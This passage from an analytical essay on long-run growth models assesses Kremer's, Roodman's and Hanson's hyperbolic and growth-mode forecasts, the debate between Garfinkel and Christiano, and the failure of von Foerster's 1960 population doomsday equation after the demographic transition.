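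The number of parameters is therefore not enough to justify Hanson's hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. With B = 1, the curve would grow 3.5-fold between 1990 and 2000, when actual output grew by a little over a third. This is strong evidence against a smooth hyperbola that output must follow on schedule, but weaker evidence against one with random shocks, which can put an economy centuries ahead of or behind the curve.

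Hanson also fitted a curve that blends three modes, with two additional parameters for how abruptly each mode replaces the one before. It also has eight parameters, and its average error is 1.7 per cent. The table shows the growth rates implied by both curves, calculated from Hanson's doubling times and the dates when each mode became dominant. In the blended curve, growth is a weighted average of about 0.08 per cent for farming and 11 per cent for industry, and industry's weight reaches one half in 2020.

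| Year | Sum of four exponentials (% a year) | Three blended modes (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1920 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 2120 | 4.6 | 8.1 |

The curves are close together for the past but imply very different futures, even if no new mode arrives. The blended curve's total squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller. If all 54 errors were independent, this would favour it by about 11 to 1. But Hanson found that the main errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so the 54 errors contain much less independent information. If they contained only as much as 15 independent errors, the odds would be about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence for deciding whether growth has already levelled off or will reach 8 per cent a year in a century.

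### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer's method treats the error in each growth rate as a single random number added at the end of the interval. In a hyperbolic process, an early shock also changes the growth that follows. With B = 1, an economy of size 100 that initially grows at 1 per cent a year reaches 200 after 50 years. If a lucky discovery had made it 10 per cent larger at the start, it would have reached 244, which is 22 per cent larger.

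Roodman built this effect into his model. At every moment, output grows at a rate that depends on its size, plus a constant that allows for depreciation, plus a random shock. Given the output at one date, the model therefore produces a range of possible outputs for the next. Roodman chose the parameters that made the actual figures most likely. He tested the method on simulated histories for which he knew the true B, and his estimates were typically off by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method.

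He fitted the model to four versions of the output series. The last column of the table shows how often errors as strongly correlated as those he found would occur if the model were correct.

| Figures used | B | Median date of infinity | Probability of such correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | below 0.1% |
| From 1,000,000 BC, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 0.3% |
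| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | below 0.1% |
| From 10,000 BC, one per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 0.7% |

Roodman slightly prefers the last version because it leaves out the time before language, when growth may have worked differently, and the yearly figures, whose short booms and slumps could lower the estimate of B. Applying the model to population instead of output gives almost the same B, 0.56, but moves the median date of infinity to 2175.

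He also tested how much errors in the old figures could affect the result. Lowering every output figure according to its uncertainty, by almost two thirds for the oldest, reduces B to 0.49, and raising them all similarly increases it to 0.62. In both cases the date moves by only three or four years. But because this test moves all the figures in the same direction, it doesn't show what would happen if one important figure, such as the one for AD 1, were wrong by itself.

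Roodman decisively rejects exponential growth on statistical grounds. In his preferred version, the historical figures are about 25 trillion times as likely under his model as under one with the same kind of shocks but no tendency to accelerate. However, the rejected model has a single underlying growth rate from 10,000 BC to 2019, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel believes in, so the result does not help to choose between hyperbolic growth and exponential growth whose rate jumped once or twice.

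The model's errors are more informative on that question. Roodman fitted the model to output from 10,000 BC to 1700 and found that it gave a probability of about 0.1 to output being at least as high as it actually was in 1820. One such result is not remarkable, but output was also unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further down the model's predicted range. The test for independence detects long runs of errors in the same direction, and all four versions fail it. Roodman wanted to know whether the great revolutions could be random noise around a smooth acceleration. He concluded that, within his model, they could not, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

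The model also leaves the timing of the Industrial Revolution largely to chance. Garfinkel notes that when Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BC with the fitted parameters, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs. A model that allows such different histories is hard to refute with the single history we have.

### Garfinkel's regression up to 1700

Growth rose sharply in the modern era, so a regression that includes this rise can't show whether growth was already accelerating before it. Garfinkel therefore ran a regression like Kremer's on population figures from 10,000 BC to 1700. The confidence interval for B, the range of values reasonably compatible with the figures, was about −0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth, and excludes 1, the value in Kremer's first model.

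The regression is not evidence that growth was steady, because it is compatible with both B = −0.2 and B = 0.5. Population grew about 150-fold over the period, so the growth rate would have fallen by almost two thirds by 1700 with the first value and risen twelvefold with the second. Garfinkel himself gives the regression little weight because the population figures are so poor.

The result also depends on how much weight each interval gets. The regression counts them all equally, whether they cover 5,000 years or 100. When Garfinkel weighted the intervals by their length, B was clearly above zero for most of the period, mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming was beginning. Without that interval, B was again not clearly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

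Christiano thinks a regression on yearly growth rates is the wrong test. He expects the chance of an acceleration to depend on how many times the economy has doubled, not on how many years have passed. In Roodman's figures, output doubled about 5.6 times between 10,000 BC and AD 1, 1.8 times between AD 1 and 1500, and 8 times between 1500 and 2019. The period since 1500 contains 4 per cent of the years but just over half the doublings. Christiano estimates that the years between 10,000 BC and 1500 provide about a third of the evidence for choosing between continuous acceleration and separate exponentials. If accelerations were equally likely in any year, those years would provide nearly all the evidence since farming began.

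### One process or several

Garfinkel doubts that one curve describes all of history, mainly because foragers, farmers and industrial societies seem to have grown in different ways. Human evolution and changes in climate may explain most population changes in the foraging era. Foragers also couldn't accumulate much capital because they kept moving camp. Farming societies could, and they grew by clearing land, spreading and improving crops and animals, and refining their methods through practice. From his reading, Garfinkel attributes much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 to new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and much less to better machines. Farming societies were still limited by getting most of their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Fossil fuels removed that limit, and organised research became a major source of growth for the first time.

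Garfinkel also argues that population size explains too little. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the Industrial Revolution's inventions. China had something like 30 times as many people, but historians usually credit it with very little technological progress in the same period. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and the difference comes from their institutions. Garfinkel reasons that if institutions can hold back one country, similar barriers could have held back every country before industrialization.

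Christiano replies that separate modes are the more complicated hypothesis because they need more parameters. He sees no prior reason to think two sudden jumps are more probable than a continuous but noisy acceleration. He thinks people take the jumps seriously mainly because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions. In his view, that impression comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. A gap of a few centuries between Britain and China is well within the random variation that a model like Roodman's allows.

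He does see a good reason for a jump when farming began. Farmed food would have been a small, fast-growing sector beside a larger, slower-growing one, the pattern Hanson uses to explain sharp changes in growth. Christiano finds no equally good reason for a jump at the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel lists seven ways in which industrial economies differ from earlier ones, including energy, transport, education, finance and research. Suppose each of the seven changes doubled the growth rate, a 128-fold increase in total. Growth would seem to accelerate continuously if the changes arrived one by one over 7,000 years, but it would look like a single transition if they all arrived within 300. Christiano therefore wants to know why they would all have arrived together.

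Garfinkel answers that historians generally think they did, whatever the reason, and that one change may have set off the next. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that growing trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Garfinkel admits that explanations of this kind never entirely satisfy him.

Christiano says that a model of three exponentials fits the figures since 1500 terribly, and Hanson's results support him. Hanson got a visibly much worse fit with a simple sum of three exponentials. To improve it, he had to either add a mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found difficult to interpret, or blend the modes so gradually that the change to industry is only half complete in 2020.

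Garfinkel replies that there is no reason to expect the transition to look like a sum of exponentials, since industry spread unevenly around the world. The figures for the period are still partly guesses, and maize and potatoes from the Americas gave population growth a boost that may never be repeated. These points are reasonable, but they make his hypothesis harder to test, because a transition that can take any shape over several centuries is compatible with many different histories. A curve with an unspecified error term has the same problem.

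### Whether the choice of curve changes the forecast

Roodman thinks much of the argument about Kremer misses the point, because any B above zero leads to infinity. The important question for him is whether B is greater than 0, not whether it equals 1. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His regression up to 1700 is good evidence against B = 1, but it doesn't rule out a value such as 0.4.

Even if growth does accelerate with size, output need not become infinite. Roodman describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can keep accelerating while output stays finite. For example, suppose growth starts at 3 per cent a year and the growth rate itself rises by 1 per cent of its value each year, to 3.03 per cent, then 3.06 per cent. Growth would pass 30 per cent a year after about 230 years, compared with 30 years for a hyperbola with B = 1. Rejecting constant growth therefore doesn't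 establish a hyperbola or show that explosive growth is near.

Roodman also argues that replacing the hyperbola with separate growth modes does not remove the explosion. If every mode brought the same number of doublings and grew 100 times as fast as the one before, each would last a hundredth as long. All the later modes together, however many there were, would last about 1 per cent as long as the first. The economy would still reach infinity at a finite date, but in jumps rather than along a smooth curve.

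That conclusion holds only if the series of modes continues without end, which a fitted sum of exponentials does not show. Roodman says he knows of no simple theory that would generate such episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. If they are, the episodic account, like the single-transition account, allows growth to stay at its present rate or slow down.

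The two sides disagree more about the past than about the future. Christiano's conclusion from the historical record about a coming acceleration is "maybe, maybe not", which he still considers an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble recent decades. Garfinkel thinks someone fully convinced of the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump in the growth rate above 50 per cent, because there have already been two.

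## Forecasting the next change from two or three earlier ones

Two past jumps in the growth rate may make a third seem likely, but its size is harder to predict. Predicting the size requires the fourth premise, that there have been enough past accelerations and that they are sufficiently alike. Hanson's forecast is the clearest test case because he published the size of each earlier speed-up and calculated the next one directly from those figures.

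### From past speed-ups to a doubling time of weeks

The table shows Hanson's preferred model, which blends three growth modes, in the version he posted online in May 2000. His "hunters" are foragers, and he uses the growth of the largest animal brains to represent growth before them. He measures each speed-up by how many times the doubling time halved, so three halvings divide it by 8 and 7.3 halvings divide it by about 150.

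| Mode | Doubling time | Halvings since the previous mode | Times faster | Next doubling time if this speed-up were repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | | | |
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 7.3 | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
| Farmers | 909 years | 7.9 | about 250 | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 7.2 | about 140 | 2.3 weeks |

He then assumes that history draws the number of halvings at random from the same distribution each time, like numbered balls from a bag whose contents never change. The three balls drawn so far read 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, so the next should be similar. Shortening the present 6.3 years by each of these amounts gives the last column. (He estimated the date of the change in much the same way, from the number of times output doubled in each mode.)

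An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 per cent. Within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

As Hanson revised the model, he forecast slightly faster growth in more cautious language. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an email announcing the first version, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The abstract of the May 2000 version gives "weeks, not years", and in its summary Hanson concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic speed-up within a century. By December 2000 he had changed "weeks" to "days", but wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" such a mode. In later wording quoted by Cold Takes, the economy "could see" the speed-up. The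 calculations below use the May figures unless another source is given.

### How wide the range should be

Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", runs only from the lowest of three values to the highest. If the values are independent and come from one distribution, a fourth is equally likely to fall below the lowest, in the lower gap, in the upper gap or above the highest, so it has a 50 per cent chance of landing outside the range. With only two earlier values the chance is two in three, and a forecaster would need 39 for the range to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the next one.

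A forecaster can calculate a 95 per cent range from fewer cases by also assuming that the halvings follow a bell curve. The standard formula for the next draw is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average of the n earlier draws and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. The multiplier t corrects for how poorly a few draws estimate the spread. It is about 2 for a large sample, 3.2 for four draws, 4.3 for three and 12.7 for two. It is so large for two because two draws can easily lie close together by luck, so their closeness is very weak evidence that the next will be close too.

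For the preferred model, m is 7.47 and s is 0.38, so the range is 7.47 ± 1.88, or 5.6 to 9.3 halvings. Halving 6.3 years that many times gives between 6.8 weeks and half a week. The table also gives results without brain size and for Hanson's other model, which adds four exponentials and gives a current doubling time of 15 years.

| Model | Halvings | Middle estimate | 95 per cent prediction interval |
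|---|---|---|---|
| Three blended modes, with brain size | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 1.9 weeks | half a week to 7 weeks |
| Three blended modes, without brain size | 7.9, 7.2 | 1.8 weeks | 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| Sum of four exponentials, with brain size | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 4.6 months | 3 hours to 480 years |

In the first row, the slowest doubling time is 14 times the fastest, which would be impressive precision for a forecast of this kind. Removing brain size hardly changes the middle estimate but raises that ratio to 43,000. In the third row, the ratio is about 1.5 million. That model has an extra case, but its cases differ so much that the extra one doesn't help.

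The upper ends of the last two intervals exceed the present doubling times of 6.3 and 15 years. A new mode can overtake an old one only by growing faster, so these values can't be taken literally. They mean the next mode might be barely faster than the current one.

So the precise forecast depends on including brain growth, although Hanson grants that this is not obviously economic growth. He includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until a land animal with hands and a large brain had evolved. That is a good reason to think brains mattered for what followed, but a much weaker reason to estimate how much faster an economy can become from the step between brain growth and population growth, which are different quantities.

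### Whether the speed-ups are independent and alike

The three speed-ups in the preferred model come from only four doubling times, and each of the middle two is used to calculate two speed-ups, so an error in farming's doubling time makes one speed-up too large and the other too small. On Kremer's figures, for instance, population doubled about every 1,870 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1. Using that figure instead of 909 years changes the three speed-ups to 7.3, 6.9 and 8.2 halvings and widens the interval to between about a day and 18 weeks.

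The middle estimate doesn't change. Going from 34 million years to 6.3 years takes 22.4 halvings in total, and the average is 22.4 divided by 3 whatever the doubling times in between. The middle estimate therefore depends on the first doubling time, the last one, and the number of changes the forecaster counts between them, but not on how fast hunters or farmers grew.

| Changes counted between brain growth and industry | Average halvings | Next doubling time |
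|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.2 | 1 day |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.9 weeks |
| 4 | 5.6 | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 4.5 | 15 weeks |

Such a list can also be read as a trend rather than as a set of random draws. In the sum of four exponentials, the last three changes are 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 halvings, each slightly less than half the one before. If that pattern continued, the next change would be about 0.9 halvings, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to about 8. All later changes together would never bring it much below 4 years, so growth would stay under about 18 per cent a year and never become explosive. Three numbers are too few to establish a trend or to show that the draws are independent, yet the two readings lead to very different forecasts.

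History also gives reasons to doubt that the two speed-ups were independent. Industry arose in dense farming societies, which could feed people who did not farm, so whatever made farming successful also shaped industry. All the human cases also come from one species on one planet. If history ran again with different crops or a different climate, both speed-ups might change together. Nobody can tell from a single run how much of their size is due to shared luck.

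The changes differed in suddenness as well. The preferred model combines an old sector x and a new sector y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is their sum. A larger value makes the change sharper, and a smaller one makes it more gradual. Hanson's fitted values are 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He takes this to mean that farming competed with hunting, while industry and farming helped each other.

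On these values, farming's share of the influence on total growth took about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, or 1 per cent of a hunter doubling time. Industry's share takes about 430 years, nearly half of a farmer doubling time. The two human transitions therefore had very different fitted lengths relative to the previous doubling time, although the fitted speed-up in growth was nearly the same size in both. A forecaster needs a reason to think that the size of the speed-up is the stable measure, beyond the fact that it has agreed so far.

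Taken literally, the simpler sum makes the idea of separate draws even stranger. Roodman points out that the sum implies the growth processes behind all the great revolutions were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, starting from different levels. A sector that doubles every 15 years and came to dominate in 1903 would have been nearly 800 doublings smaller in 10,000 BC, far less than one person's output. Something must have started the industrial mode much later. The fitted curve contains no information about what that was, so it can't be used to tell whether a similar event is due.

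### Choices made after seeing the figures

A researcher who can arrange the same figures in several ways may find a pattern that partly reflects the arrangement. This can happen without dishonesty, and Hanson is open about most of what he did. He made at least four choices after seeing the historical record.

Hanson chose to follow output, but population figures give smaller speed-ups. Newberry's survey puts typical population growth at about 0.1 per cent a year in the farming era and 1 per cent since 1750. That is a tenfold speed-up, or 3.3 halvings of the doubling time, compared with Hanson's 7.2. For the change to farming, the genetic study that Newberry cites found a fivefold rise in the growth rate over earlier expansions of foragers, compared with Hanson's 250-fold. If the present economy doubles every 15 years, a fivefold speed-up would cut the doubling time to 3 years, and a tenfold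 speed-up would cut it to 18 months.

Output is a better measure than population for the industrial era because incomes rose too, so the tenfold figure understates economic change. The fivefold figure compares farmers with foragers who were already expanding, rather than with an average that includes the foragers' collapses. A forecaster could defend either comparison, but their results differ by a factor of 50, far more than the spread in Hanson's three draws.

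Some other choices of variable matter less. Hanson derived his 34-million-year doubling time for brains from two trends. The body mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Using body mass alone would have changed the 2.1 weeks in his table to about 1 week, and using relative brain size alone would have changed it to about 1.5 weeks.

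His starting date determines how many speed-ups he can count. A record that begins in 10,000 BC contains one, from farming to industry. Starting two million years ago adds a second, and starting with animals 550 million years ago adds a third. One speed-up is not enough to estimate a spread, and the precise interval appears only when the third is included.

The number of modes has to be considered together with the way they combine, because the more flexible blend fits about as well with three terms as the simple sum does with four. But the blend replaces two recent speed-ups of 3.9 and 1.9 halvings with one of 7.2, which turns an irregular series into a regular one. If speed-ups were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 halvings, three of them would lie as close together as 7.2, 7.3 and 7.9 only about once in 70 tries. This agreement would be striking if it appeared in both models,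 but it appears only in the blend.

The blend also yields the 6.3 years, far shorter than the observed 15 years or so, because it treats the change to industry as only half complete. Hanson has some support for this figure, since the blend gave 6.4 years when he fitted it to data ending in 1900. But that fit also put the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020, and it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold.

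Later versions of the forecast switch between the two doubling times. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, suggests human-level machine intelligence as a possible cause of the next transition. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib (2008), he expects a 60- to 250-fold speed-up if the pattern of the past two transitions holds, so that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. A week to a month fits much better with a current doubling time of 6.3 years.

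On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson has since summarised the four doubling times as roughly 35 million, 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years. These rounded figures imply that the doubling time halved 7.1, 8.0 and 6.1 times in the three transitions, and the same formula gives an interval of a day and a half to three years for the next doubling time. The forecast therefore loses most of its precision when it uses today's observed doubling time, even with brains included.

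The same post also reports that the typical group grows from 30 people among foragers to 1,000 among farmers and a million in industry, each roughly the square of the one before. Each mode's main cycle (ice ages for foragers, the rise and fall of empires for farmers, and business cycles for industry) lasts about a quarter to a third of the mode's doubling time. If these patterns continue, the next mode should have groups of a trillion and a main cycle of about a week. Hanson says he has no idea why the cycles fit the pattern.

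Such regularities are easy to find when there are three cases and many features to compare. Suppose each feature has a 10 per cent chance of looking regular across three modes by luck. Someone who checks 20 features then has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one regularity. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested a remedy, hoping that Hanson would in future declare his tests before seeing the data.

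Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* proposes a future test of its model. It predicts that within a century or so, and over about five years, the economy will change to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster. This test was chosen before the result could be known, but a forecaster who needs to know now whether to believe the model can't wait for it.

### What a few cases can support

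In Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds to the complaint about small samples by granting that we can't be very sure of patterns at the largest scale, but he thinks "we'd be crazy not to notice" them. Cold Takes similarly says there aren't very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but that the extrapolation still looks reasonable as a best guess.

The method would have roughly worked for the change from farming to industry. The first two speed-ups halved the doubling time 7.3 and 7.9 times. Someone who knew only those two and applied them to farming's doubling time of 909 years would have forecast a next doubling time of 4 to 6 years. The blend gives 6.3 years for industry and the observed figure is about 15, so the forecast would have been within a factor of four, which is good for a change of this size. But the prediction interval from those two cases runs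 from two and a half weeks to 450 years, so many other outcomes would also have counted as successes.

Even wide intervals can help show whether growth would be explosive, meaning at least 30 per cent a year, or a doubling time of about 2.6 years or less. If a new mode arrives and the assumptions behind the intervals hold, the chance that it brings explosive growth is over 99 per cent in the preferred model, 97 per cent without brain size, and 77 per cent in the sum of exponentials. The few cases therefore support the claim that another change of this kind would probably be explosive, though they can't show whether output would double in days or years. That support disappears if the speed-ups are shrinking, and is much weaker if a fivefold or tenfold change is typical. The cases also don't show whether a new mode will arrive, since the draws include only changes that raised growth.

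Hanson does state his conclusion cautiously. Besides writing "weakly suggests", he complained on Overcoming Bias that the published magazine article opened "a bit too boldly", with "I expect" where his draft had said that such a change "may" follow. This caution is a fair defence against the charge of overconfidence, but a weaker defence of the predicted doubling time. Readers can tell from "weakly" that the new mode may never appear, but not that its doubling time could be hours or years if it does.

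The remaining option is to find more cases. People began farming independently in several regions, and each origin might count as a separate speed-up. These local cases could improve the estimate for farming by showing whether it usually raised growth fivefold, 250-fold or, as Zahid and colleagues' comparison with foragers of the same period suggests, hardly at all.

However, ten origins of farming are ten measurements of one kind of change. Even if they fixed the figure for farming at exactly 7.9 halvings, a forecaster who left out brain size would still have only two kinds of change, at 7.9 and 7.2, and an interval from 1.4 hours to 7 years. If she instead counted ten farming regions at 7.9 and ten industrialising countries at 7.2 as 20 independent cases, her interval would narrow to one to three weeks. Yet she would have learned nothing about how a third kind of change might differ from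 the first two. The industrialising countries would be especially poor as independent cases, because most of them copied methods from earlier ones.

Relying on the regions where farming began also creates a selection problem because, according to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, "pristine examples are not representative". While the people of Abu Hureyra, an early village in what is now Syria, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering wild plants. A forecast about the world economy depends on how fast growth rose once farming had spread to these other people, and the places that started first may be a poor guide to that.

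## Trends that broke, and the causes behind them

A curve can fit the past closely and still fail once the process behind it changes. The fifth premise is that this has not happened permanently. The doomsday forecast of 1960 is a useful test case because it has a published equation, another 66 years of data have accumulated, and demographers know fairly well why population stopped following the curve.

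### The equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with a standard idea from ecology. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so they breed less successfully as their number rises, and the population levels off. People might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. If a larger coalition copes better with nature, the growth rate should rise with the number of people, and B in the growth equation would be above zero.

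To test this, they fitted a curve to their 24 estimates of world population, after discarding those that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population and t is the year. The exponent corresponds to B = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, almost exactly the value in the model Kremer published 33 years later. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before 2026.87, when N becomes infinite. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The day itself meant nothing, since the standard error of the date was five and a half years.

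The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent. The fit looks much worse for AD 1. The equation gives a population of 95 million, while the estimates listed by the U.S. Census Bureau range from 170 to 400 million.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that, with the same method, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the method seemed to have worked for more than a thousand years.

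The forecast held only if population kept growing as it had, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect infinity. He and his colleagues wanted society to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate roughly in half. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so that people would run out of room before they ran out of food.

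### The demographers' objections

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to the journal Science, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the words "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" from them. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* (2026), the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke. Von Foerster's group answered that births and deaths alone might explain a population of fruit flies but not one of people, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist for help with the equations. Another critic, Harold Dorn, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

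The demographers' best argument was that biology limits how fast a population can double. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) gives the simplest version, that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. The equation's doubling time doesn't fall below nine months until the middle of 2025, so this version hardly limits the forecast. But the real limit is much tighter. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. The equation's doubling time drops below 20 years in 1987 and below 10 years in 2007. A demographer could therefore have said in 1960 that the curve would fail by about the end of the century, without knowing future birth rates.

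### Prediction and fact

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Error in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 3.4 times the actual figure |

When 13 November 2026 came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

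The hyperbolic forecast of world population stayed within about 12 per cent of the actual figure for 40 years and beat many professional projections. In an essay for Science described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall writes that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that hyperbolic growth consistently did better. Forecasters who expected population to reach a ceiling did even worse. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others repeatedly predicted a maximum population, and that the world passed each one without a pause.

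Population growth fell behind the equation's predictions well before about 1993, when most accounts say the equation stopped holding. The world had more people in 1975 than the equation predicted, and this lead hid the slower growth for almost two decades. By the equation, going from 4 to 5 billion people should have taken about 9 years, but it took 13, from 1974 to 1987. The next billion should have taken about 6 years and took 12.

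In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). The title was correct, because the equation gives 4.66 billion for that year and the actual figure was 5 billion. But population was already growing too slowly to keep up with the equation. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* likewise describes population as ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. By the calculation above, the curve overtook the actual figure within about a year of that date. A forecaster who checks only the level of a series can miss a change in its growth rate for a long time.

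### The demographic transition

Growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, while families are still having many children, so population grows unusually fast. Birth rates fall later and growth slows down again. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a report by Czech public television, lists the five causes that researchers mention most often:

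- Couples plan how many children to have.
- More women study and have careers, and so have children later.
- Contraception is easier to get.
- Raising children costs more in cities than in the countryside.
- Fewer children die, so parents need fewer births to be confident that some will survive.

None of these causes is a shortage of food or space. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* observes that war, poverty, hunger and infectious disease do not seem to have slowed global population growth at all, and that only the spread of lower fertility has begun to do so. Von Foerster's group was therefore right that technology would keep up with population growth. The birth rate also fell to slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut they had asked for, without a central authority controlling it.

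The demographic transition broke the link between more output and more people in Kremer's loop. Parents in richer societies could afford more children than their grandparents had, but they chose to have fewer, so extra output raised living standards instead.

The size of the change shows up in the growth equation. World population growth peaked at about 2.2 per cent a year in 1964, when there were about 3.3 billion people, and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023, when there were about 8.1 billion. Solving for the exponent between those two dates gives

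B = ln(0.9/2.2) / ln(8.1/3.3) = −1.0

Before 1960 the fitted exponent was +1, meaning that the population growth rate doubled when the population doubled. Since 1964 the exponent has been about −1, so the growth rate has fallen by half for each doubling. With an exponent of −1, the world adds the same number of people every year. It added about 73 million in 1964 and 74 million in 2023.

The transition may also explain why the equation seemed to work for so long after 1960. Death rates in poorer countries fell quickly in the middle of the century, partly because of medicines and public health measures developed elsewhere. This pushed population above the curve. Falling birth rates then slowed growth, and the curve overtook population in the 1990s. If so, part of the agreement after 1960 came from two departures from the old pattern that happened to offset each other, and it gave little support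 to the theory behind the equation.

### Growth in output since 1960

Output can grow without population growth. AI Impacts examined whether output has kept to its old trend, using De Long's series without his adjustment for new goods and plotting the growth rate against the size of the economy instead of the date. Over the whole record, doubling the economy raised its growth rate by roughly 40 to 70 per cent, so B, the exponent relating the growth rate to output, was between 0.5 and 0.75. If the trend from 1300 to 1950 had continued, output would have reached infinity in the later twentieth century. Instead, growth dropped far below the trend, and the growth rate fell over the last half-century.

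Dividing the period into doublings makes the slowdown easy to see. The first two rows below use Maddison's figures for world output, and the last uses the 19-year doubling that preceded Roodman's forecast.

| Doubling of output | Years taken | Output growth (% a year) | Population growth (% a year) | Growth of output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1974 | 14 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
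| 1974 to 1998 | 24 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 19 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

If B had been 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate, a 14-year doubling would have been followed by one of just under 10 years and then one of 6 or 7 years.

The slowdown since 1960 covers about a fifth of all the growth since farming began, if growth is measured in doublings of output, as Christiano recommends. Output has doubled about three times since 1960, out of roughly 15 doublings since 10,000 BC. The slowdown also falls in the part of the record with the best figures. A defender of the long trend could answer that growth has paused before, and that 60 years is only half a per cent of a 12,000-year record. But a forecaster who uses doublings to give the Industrial Revolution its full weight has to measure the slowdown the same way.

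Output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points between the first and last rows. Slower population growth accounts for 0.9 points of that, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest. Growth was also unusually fast in the years after 1960 because Japan and much of Europe were catching up with the United States, so some decline was likely anyway.

Kremer's first model has a more serious problem. The world had more than twice as many people in 2019 as in 1964, so the model implies that technology should have improved more than twice as fast, even with falling birth rates. Growth in output per person, an imperfect measure of technological progress, has not sped up that much. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while world population has multiplied about eightfold. The link from people to ideas seems to have weakened as well,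 perhaps because the easier discoveries came first. If machines restored only the link from output to researchers, the old acceleration might not return.

### Hanson's test on data up to 1900

When Hanson fitted his models to figures up to 1900, the sum of four exponentials forecast the next century much better than the blend of modes did. It predicted 35-fold growth in output, and output grew 37-fold. A hyperbola would have done very badly, judging by the dates AI Impacts calculated.

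This is the best forecasting record of any of these curves, but it is weaker than it looks. Hanson chose the number of exponentials after seeing the whole record, and fitted only the growth rates and levels to the earlier data. In his full fit, the industrial term overtakes the others in 1903, three years after the test data end, so someone working in 1900 would have had little reason to include it. The 37-fold growth also includes De Long's adjustment for new goods. On Maddison's unadjusted figures, output grew about 19-fold.

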